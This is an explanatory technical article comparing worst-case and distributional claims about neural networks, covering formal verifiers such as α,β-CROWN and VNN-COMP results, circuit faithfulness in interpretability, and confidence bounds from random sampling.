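# Worst-case and average-case claims about neural networks, and the certificates that support them

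## The two kinds of claim and how they are related

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs score well on a large collection of examples. The network's behaviour on other inputs does not follow from anything its makers wrote down, so people who want to rely on it need some other basis for claims about what it will do.

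A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set, for example that a network gives a photograph and every image within a certain distance of it the same label. A distributional, or average-case, claim concerns an average or a probability over inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, for example that the network labels 99% of such images correctly. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, mostly yields worst-case claims about networks. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, mostly yields distributional ones. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, finds that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems. It finds probabilistic guarantees more feasible, but they can miss rare events and depend on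 assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice.

### Four forms of claim

Stating either kind of claim exactly requires a measure of how badly the network does on an input x. This measure is the loss, ℓ(x), which is never negative and is zero when the output is perfect. If only passing or failing matters, the loss is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Let S be a set of inputs and D a probability distribution over inputs.

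Now take a network with a million possible inputs, all equally likely. It passes on 999,999 of them and fails on one, x*. With S as the whole million, the four usual forms of claim come out like this:

| Form | Written out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | ℓ(x) ≤ b for all x in S | False for every b below 1 |
| Expected loss | E[ℓ(x)] ≤ b, with x drawn from D | True with b = 0.000001 |
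| Violation probability | Pr[x fails] ≤ p, with x drawn from D | True with p = 0.000001 |
| Percentile | Pr[ℓ(x) ≤ t] ≥ q, with x drawn from D | True with t = 0 and q = 0.999999 |

A percentile claim is equivalent to a violation-probability claim. "The 99th percentile of the loss is at most 0.3" means that at most 1% of inputs have a loss above 0.3. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) aim for this middle ground between worst-case and average-case claims in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where they train image classifiers to withstand most small disturbances of an image instead of all of them. As *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) points out, the worst-case question is only whether a classifier's probability of answering consistently under disturbance is below one, so a network that fails on half the disturbances gets the same verdict as one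 that fails on very few.

How much the single failure matters depends on who picks the inputs. At a million random queries a day, the example network fails about once a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually. A person who knows x* can make the network fail every time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study tiny probabilities because rare inputs can become much more common when the distribution shifts, especially when someone shifts it on purpose, for example by writing "jailbreak" prompts to get around a language model's safety training.

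If a new distribution makes no input more than K times as likely as it was under D, the violation probability grows by at most a factor of K. In the example, K can reach a million, so the violation probability can rise from one in a million to 1. A worst-case claim over S amounts to an expected-loss claim for every distribution on S, so it still holds after any shift that stays inside S.

### Certificates, and three numbers that are easy to confuse

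A certificate is evidence for a claim, in a form that someone other than its maker can check by a fixed procedure. The checker is the person or program that checks it. A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim.

Three certificates for the example network show how much certificates can differ. In the first, the network's maker provides the output for each of the million inputs, and the checker reruns them all. This establishes with no chance of error that the violation probability is exactly one in a million, but it takes a million runs of the network. In the second, the checker draws 3,000 inputs at random, sees no failure, and asserts that the violation probability is at most 0.1%. This procedure has a confidence of 95%, because if the true probability were higher, 3,000 draws without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. In the third, the maker claims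 that accuracy is at least 0%. This claim is sound and takes no computation to check, but it is a vacuous bound, meaning that it is valid but gives no information about the network.

The bound measures how strong the claim is. The confidence, 1 − δ, is the guaranteed probability, over the random draw of samples, that the procedure yields a true claim. Checking the claim also takes some amount of computation. Each of these three quantities can change while another stays fixed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) certified the accuracy of small networks that pick out the largest of four numbers. Running every input took about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gave an average bound of 99.92%. A proof that used the networks' structure took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and gave 95.31%. Both methods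 are sound, so reducing the computation weakened the bound but not the confidence.

People most often confuse the bound with the confidence, since both look like percentages. A theorem in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a separate number for each. It states that, with probability at least ψ, a computed lower limit on the network's output holds for at least a fraction R of inputs. If both are 99%, one run of the procedure in a hundred may produce a limit that fails on more than 1% of inputs. Even when a run succeeds, its limit may fail on up to 1% of inputs, and raising ψ does not reduce that share.

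Certifying a claim with more confidence also takes more trials. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a rule that asserts a claim with error probability at most α, whatever the truth about the network. It proves that a rule sure to assert the claim when it is true needs, on average, at least log(1/α)/D trials. Here D is an "information distance" that measures how well one trial can separate the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. Suppose a version of the example network never failed, and an experimenter wanted to certify this by drawing inputs at random and recording only passes and failures. The most similar network that does fail would fail on one input in a million, so D is about one millionth. For α = 5%, the minimum is about three million trials, three times as many as running every input once, and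 it grows without limit as α approaches zero.

The certificate that refutes a worst-case claim is the failing input x* itself. The checker runs the network only once, even if the maker needed a million runs to find x*. A search that finds no failure certifies nothing about the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the largest possible error over a set of inputs, using an attack for the lower bound and a verifier for the upper bound.

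### From the worst case to the average

Suppose ℓ(x) ≤ b for every x in S, and S contains every input that D can produce (the support of D). Then the loss on inputs drawn from D never exceeds b, so the expected loss and every percentile of the loss are at most b.

The condition on the support matters because if D produces an input outside S with probability η, the violation probability can be as high as η, and the expected loss can be as high as b + ηB, where B is the largest loss possible. Much of formal verification concerns local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input. Such a proof may cover infinitely many inputs, but if D gives that region almost no probability, the proof implies almost nothing about the average. In the running example, a proof for a thousand chosen inputs leaves η at 99.9%.

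An average also yields a probability, through Markov's inequality. Suppose a fraction p of inputs have a loss of t or more. Those inputs alone contribute at least p × t to the average, and the others cannot pull it down, because no loss is negative. Hence

Pr[ℓ(x) ≥ t] ≤ E[ℓ(x)] / t.

With an average loss of 0.01, at most 2% of inputs can have a loss of 0.5 or more, and the 99th percentile is at most 1. In the example, the inequality gives a violation probability of at most one in a million, which equals the true probability.

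Converting a probability bound back into a bound on the average requires an upper limit on the loss. Suppose the loss at x* is a billion instead of 1. The violation probability and the 99.9999th percentile do not change, but the expected loss rises from a millionth to a thousand. This can happen with language models because their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word, has no upper limit. If the loss never exceeds B, and exceeds t with probability at most p, then the expected loss is at most t + pB.

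### From the average to the worst case

The example's excellent average does not rule out a failure at x*. A worst-case conclusion needs an additional condition, such as a minimum probability for each input. If D gives every input in S a probability of at least m, a single failure adds at least m to the violation probability, so a violation probability below m must be zero. In the example, m is one in a million. A certificate for "less than one in a million" would prove the worst-case claim, but the bound that actually holds is "at most one in a million", which allows a failure at x*.

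This is feasible for small input spaces. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied take four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so they have about 16.8 million possible inputs. But even the small language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 7 × 10^46 prompts of ten tokens. If all of these were equally likely, m would be about 10^-47. The probabilities Wu and Hilton tried to estimate lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and to learn the true values they had to run each model on more than four billion random prompts per distribution. If inputs vary continuously and D spreads its probability smoothly over them, each input has probability zero, so there is no floor.

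*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a continuous counterpart of the million-input example. The inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify which sphere a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. The researchers then found errors by moving points along the spheres in directions that raised the loss. These errors were ordinary inputs from the distribution, since every point on a sphere was as likely as any other on the same sphere. The nearest error they found to a typical point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

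Their second experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that improving the average case also improves the worst case. They started a simpler network from weights that classified every point correctly and continued training it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network was misclassifying points again.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this dataset even a small error rate means that most points are close to an error, whatever the network. The average distance to the nearest error can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the dimension, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For n = 500, this limit is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 at one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles it. The theorem concerns spheres and doesn't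 justify applying these figures to photographs or text, but it shows how a good distributional claim can guarantee that a local worst-case claim is false.

The other sufficient assumption is smoothness. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. If the loss has this property and every input in S lies within ρ of a tested input, then no loss in S exceeds the worst tested loss by more than Lρ. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) proves a version of this bound for a function and its learned approximation. If both have constant L and they agree to within ε at the tested points, they differ by at most ε + 2Lρ anywhere in S.

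The problem is that the number of tests needed to get within ρ of every input grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Let each input have d coordinates between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. Cutting each side into ten parts gives 10^d cells, and with one test in each cell, every input lies within 0.1 of a test. This takes 100 tests for two coordinates, ten billion for ten, and 10^784 for a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Even the best placement needs at least 5^d tests, because each test covers at most a cube with sides of 0.2.

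Random tests do worse, since some cells get several before others get any. With K equal cells and M uniform draws, the probability of leaving at least one cell empty is at most K(1 − 1/K)^M, by the bound in *An Omitted Mode*. Bringing this bound below 5% takes about 760 draws for two coordinates and about 260 billion for ten.

Smoothness also lets one bound the worst case from the average alone, but this too becomes much harder as the dimension d grows. Suppose inputs are uniform over the cube and L is 5. If the loss reaches 1 at some point, it is at least 0.5 everywhere within 0.1 of that point. That region fills at least 0.1^d of the cube, so the average loss is at least 0.5 × 0.1^d. To rule out a loss of 1 anywhere this way, one would have to certify an average below 0.005 in two dimensions and below 5 × 10^-101 in a hundred.

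This all assumes that L is known. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that deciding whether L reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for a simple class of networks with one hidden layer, so no efficient general method is known. A certificate needs only an upper bound on L, and designers can build a network with a known bound, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does for its benchmark. But a loose bound increases the number of cells to check. Doubling the bound doubles the number of cuts along each side and multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. The method also doesn't help with the million-input network, because no known relation ties the result at x* to the results at other inputs.

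### Why interpretability deals in averages

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as examining a network's internal computations to characterise how it produces its behaviour. Researchers study the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Researchers call a subset of a transformer's components and their connections a circuit when they claim that it carries out a particular behaviour.

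*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses an example in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73. To test a circuit proposed for this task, researchers ablate the rest of the model, which means they replace its activations with values that carry no information about the task. They can set the activations to zero, or copy them from a run on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, which keeps the text natural but removes the constraint. The circuit is faithful if it still behaves as the full model does.

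Shi and colleagues write faithfulness as

F(M, C) = E[ |s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y)| ], with (x, y) drawn from D,

where M is the model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, y the correct answer, and s a score for the output. (They allow other measures of difference too.) A lower value means a more faithful circuit. This is an expected loss, with disagreement between circuit and model as the loss. Barez and colleagues define the effect of intervening on a component in the same way, as an expectation over prompts that elicit the behaviour.

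Researchers who study circuits have several reasons for making average-case claims. They use a dataset of queries to define the capability under study, and a capability such as "comparing years in English sentences" has no agreed boundary that could serve as the set S in a worst-case claim. Measurements on single prompts are noisy, so researchers pool them over many prompts. The main reason is that circuits are approximations. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a claim that it matches the model exactly on every input would be false. Work that goes beyond measurement often makes average-case claims too. Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on an expected score, and Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of an algorithm that takes an explanation of a network and estimates an expectation from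 it.

An average of this kind can hide the one input that matters. Suppose a circuit matches the million-input network on every input except x*, where a component outside the circuit causes the failure. The average disagreement is one in a million, so by any ordinary standard the circuit is an excellent account of the network, even though it omits the only component that ever does harm. The case is artificial, but Barez and colleagues warn that components outside a circuit may play important roles, such as handling edge cases.

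A few researchers do make claims about every input. Ladner and Althoff study interpretable replacement networks, which are simpler networks that stand in for part of a model so that people can read its activations. They call a replacement δ-equivalent if its output differs from the original's by at most δ for all activations in a stated set. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that an automated solver checked a circuit for closing quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, on every input in a set of 1,280. A claim about how a model handles one prompt, which Barez and colleagues call query-level, is both a worst-case and an average-case claim, because the worst case and the average are the same when there is only one input.

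## Formal verification of every input in a region

Most regions contain too many inputs to test one by one, so proving a claim about all of them requires reasoning about the network's arithmetic. A verifier is a program that does this reasoning. Given a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, it tries to determine whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output.

### The verification query

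Suppose a network correctly labels a small colour picture "dog". The picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A query about local robustness then consists of:

- **An input region.** It contains every picture whose numbers each differ from the original's by at most ε, the perturbation radius. With ε = 2/255, each colour value can move by two steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. That allows up to 5^3072, or about 10^2147, different image files, plus every value in between.
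- **A network**, with its weights fixed.
- **A forbidden output.** Here it is any output in which another label scores at least as high as "dog".

The verifier looks for a picture in the region that produces a forbidden output. If it proves that none exists, the property holds, and it reports "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable. If it finds one, it reports "SAT" and returns the picture as a counterexample. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, sets a time limit for each query (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A verifier that runs out of time has not determined whether the property holds.

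The region does not have to surround a data point. ACAS Xu, a long-standing test case, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and a property can cover a range of these states.

### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

A neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. The most common one in verification is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The following network adds ReLUs to an example that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*:

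z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the forbidden output is y ≥ 2.5. The largest possible value of y is 2, so the property holds, but a verifier has to prove it.

Interval bound propagation is the method that requires the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a sum, it uses the upper limit of every term with a positive weight and the lower limit of every term with a negative weight. Here z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a number from 0 to 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to exclude 2.5.

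To reach 4, both sums would have to equal 2. But z₁ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then z₂ is 0. The method can't account for this dependence because it stores only a range for each neuron. The resulting error compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some intermediate steps in a tighter method, on networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds changed by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

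The tighter method is linear relaxation, and its best-known version is CROWN. It keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. ReLU is not linear, but if z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then a straight line lies above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, so the bound is now 3.

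Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU and can serve as its lower bound, but the choice of α can matter a lot. In the example, setting α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, so the lower bound is −2, while α = 0 gives the exact answer, 0. The α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

No choice of slopes brings the upper bound of 3 down, since only the upper line enters it. The remaining error comes from the bend in ReLU at zero, and the way to remove it is to treat the two sides of the bend separately. Once the sign of z is known, ReLU is exactly linear. Branch and bound splits the problem on the sign of one neuron, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is still too weak:

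| Case | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ < 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2.

Each case also shrinks the region, since z₁ < 0 removes half of the square of possible inputs. The example doesn't use that fact, but many proofs need it. Suppose a verifier must bound x₁ + 2x₂ where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Over the full square the expression reaches 3, but the constraint lowers the bound to 1. Subtracting x₁ + x₂, which is never positive here, cannot lower the expression, and it leaves x₂, which is at most 1. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) builds this step into bound propagation, with an adjustable multiplier β for each split. The method was up to a thousand times faster than earlier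 verifiers, which called a linear-programming solver for every case, and it can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these techniques and won VNN-COMP 2026.

### Why some queries stay out of reach

Every split can double the number of cases, so a network with n neurons of uncertain sign may need up to 2^n cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not limited to one method. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a verification query. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

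A 3-SAT problem can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The input region also contains values between 0 and 1, but requiring ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½) to be zero rules them out for a, because within the region that expression is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. With one such neuron for each clause and one such expression for each variable, an input that makes them all zero exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

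NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries, and many practical ones are easier. Edoardo Manino built a VNN-COMP benchmark from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four of the 2026 entrants solved all 100 of its queries. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that more neurons have an uncertain sign, which makes the property harder to prove even though the function stays the same.

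A complete verifier, such as one using branch and bound, settles every query if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier computes its bounds and stops, so it may return "unknown" for a property that is true. Either kind can be sound. Results from the 2026 competition give some idea of how much completeness helps. An entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. They were much closer on counterexamples, finding 1,007 and 1,182 respectively. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, on hardware of equal cost, which may explain part of the gap.

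Splitting doesn't always verify more queries than a better first bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports benchmarks on which an incomplete method verified more queries than branch-and-bound tools that had 150 seconds per query.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 16 benchmarks in the main track. These are α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on six of the benchmarks:

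| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
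| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude pictures that plain CROWN could already verify, to keep the tests hard, so the table doesn't give success rates for typical queries. Still, it shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Every query on the largest network was settled, partly because some of them let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller and have only two or three layers, yet 77 of their 200 queries remained unsettled at a radius of 1/255.

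Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. An attention head computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each token it can read. It multiplies the query by each key to get scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst case of a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query varies and each token ranges over a box. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, Ataei's bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. When CROWN fails to prove that a model is robust, the reason may therefore be loose bounds rather than a fragile model.

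*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives run times for verifying whole transformers that classify the sentiment of a sentence. The verifier searched for the largest radius within which it could prove that varying one word's vector would not change the classification. An existing method took under 0.1 seconds on average for one layer and 8 to 11 seconds for six. The paper's optimised method proved radii up to 3.6 times larger, but took 11 to 16 minutes for six layers.

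A small increase in the radius can greatly reduce the share of inputs that a method can certify. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) tests this kind of verification on a small attention network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Among correctly classified images, its method certified 91.6% at a radius of 0.02, 77.8% at 0.03 and 26.0% at 0.05. CROWN certified 73.8%, 20.3% and 0.2% at the same radii. With all ten digits, even the paper's method certified only 1.2% at 0.03.

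For language models, the results so far concern single layers or the first few. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies 47.9% of one type of query about attention in GPT-2's second layer at a radius of 0.001, where CROWN certifies 0.2%. Ladner and Althoff verify interpretable replacement networks for GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They build each layer's input region from the activations of sampled inputs instead of carrying one region through the whole network. The separate proofs would combine into one if each layer's outputs provably stayed inside the next layer's region. At layer 6, the regions are about five times too small for that.

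Memory also limits verification. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons needed about 4 gigabytes for its weights but almost 27 for verification. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed. Randomized smoothing avoids these calculations. It obtains local robustness by sampling, adding random noise to the input and taking a vote over the answers.

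### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise local robustness proofs by certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the network is correct and a verifier has proved that the answer stays the same everywhere within ε of the input. Certified accuracy is therefore an average over test inputs, but each proof it counts supports a worst-case claim about the region around one input.

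For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen supplied networks trained to be easy to certify. One of them labels 83.54% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. At ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the pictures and reached the limit of 1,000 seconds on another 6.58%, so the network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of them. For a wider version of the network, the certified share was lower, at 60.28%, but 14.33% timed out, so it could be robust on as many as 74.61%. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, and here it doesn't show which network is more robust. Getting better numbers would also take a lot of computing. The 2,994 timeouts across Kaulen's six networks already amount to about 35 days if run one after another.

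If the test pictures are independent draws from a distribution D, then with 95% confidence, the share of new draws from D that α,β-CROWN could certify is within about one percentage point of 66.04%. This is a distributional claim, and it doesn't identify which new pictures are safe. Finding out requires running the verifier on each one.

Verifying small cubes around 10,000 test pictures gives no guarantee for inputs that are far from the test set and that the data distribution D rarely or never produces. Together, the cubes fill less than 10^-5539 of the space of possible pictures. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but it also contains photographs that matter, such as a dog from the test set seen from another angle or in the rain. Almost any second photograph of the dog would differ from the first by more than 2/255 in some pixel, which puts it outside the first one's cube. Adding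 up the probability of the verified regions under D gives a bound on the violation probability, but small cubes around test pictures cover too little of what D produces for this bound to be useful.

Some proofs cover every input a system can meet. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP uses small networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 weights, for control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. Its properties must hold across the entire bounded state space. Three verifiers settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

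### What a checker has to redo and trust

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a verifier that reports only "UNSAT" provides no evidence to check. In VNN-COMP 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's proposers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one such penalty, on a benchmark whose makers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

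*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. Instead, the verifier can write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this proof as a tree of case splits, with a list of numbers at each final case that shows the case is impossible.

In the two-neuron network, take the case where both sums are at least zero, so that y = 2x₁. A forbidden output would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, while the region requires x₁ ≤ 1. Write the two conditions as −2x₁ ≤ −2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1, then add the first to twice the second. The result is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no such input exists. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. In general, the conditions have the form Av ≤ b, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025)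 lists what the checker must confirm about the multipliers λ:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0.

The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the conditions describe the network correctly. It is given the splits and multipliers, which take the most computation to find, but it still has to go through every final case. A proof with millions of splits therefore also takes a long time to check.

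Users must trust the checker, which is itself a program. Marabou, a verifier that produces such proofs, has a built-in checker that uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes exact fractions instead, so that solver errors cannot go undetected. Researchers have also built a checker and proved it correct. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "UNSAT" answers, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

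Rounding causes a deeper problem, because most verifiers analyze an ideal network with exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 returns x in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the addition rounds x away and the program returns 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues for this reason that the ideal network is the wrong target for verification.

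Verifying the program that actually runs is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that standard file formats for networks leave out details such as number types and optimisations. General software verifiers can analyse the code itself, but they scale poorly to large networks and often gave wrong answers in some earlier tests. Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. VNN-COMP used to allow small violations of the query's conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region. If its output meets the forbidden condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

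A correct proof can also cover the wrong region. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a classifier has to recognise indoor objects while the camera moves, as a robot's would, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For text, the region is hard to define. The safeNLP benchmark takes a sentence, generates variants with the same meaning, and uses a separate language model to convert each into 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains the results. The box may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated, and it contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not be real sentences. The proofs cover only the small classifier that reads the 30 numbers, not the language model that produces them.

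## Certificates from random samples of a fixed network

A certificate from random samples requires only the network's outputs, whereas a verifier has to follow the arithmetic inside the network. We draw n inputs independently from a distribution D, run the network on each, count the failures k, and report an upper bound on the violation probability p with confidence 1 − δ. The network must be fixed before the inputs are drawn, so that each run fails independently with the same probability p.

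### From a count of failures to a bound

The observed rate k/n is the natural estimate of p, but a lucky sample can make it too low. Hoeffding's bound limits how likely this is, and it works for any loss between 0 and 1. Let μ be the expected loss under D and m the average loss in the sample. Write Y = μ − ℓ(x) for the shortfall on one input, which averages zero. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the summed shortfalls gives, for any s > 0,

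Pr[μ − m ≥ t] ≤ (E[e^(sY)])ⁿ · e^(−snt).

The expectation splits into n equal factors because the draws are independent. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8). To see why, take the logarithm of E[e^(sY)] as a function of s. Its value and slope are zero at s = 0, and its second derivative is the variance of Y under a reweighted distribution. That variance never exceeds 1/4, because Y stays inside an interval of length 1. The choice s = 4t makes the right-hand side smallest, at e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

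μ ≤ m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, no matter how few failures occur. The bound is loose for rare failures because it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs only when the failure probability is one half.

The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this by using the exact distribution of the count. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives it by testing every candidate value of p. A candidate is rejected if it would make a count as low as k too improbable, with a probability of δ or less. Since this probability falls as p rises, the surviving candidates run from zero up to the value that solves

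Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The procedure rejects the true p with probability at most δ, so the bound has confidence 1 − δ. Software finds the solution as the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In Scholz's example, 12 failures in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and a 95% upper bound of 1.21%. Hoeffding's bound for the same data is 3.8%.

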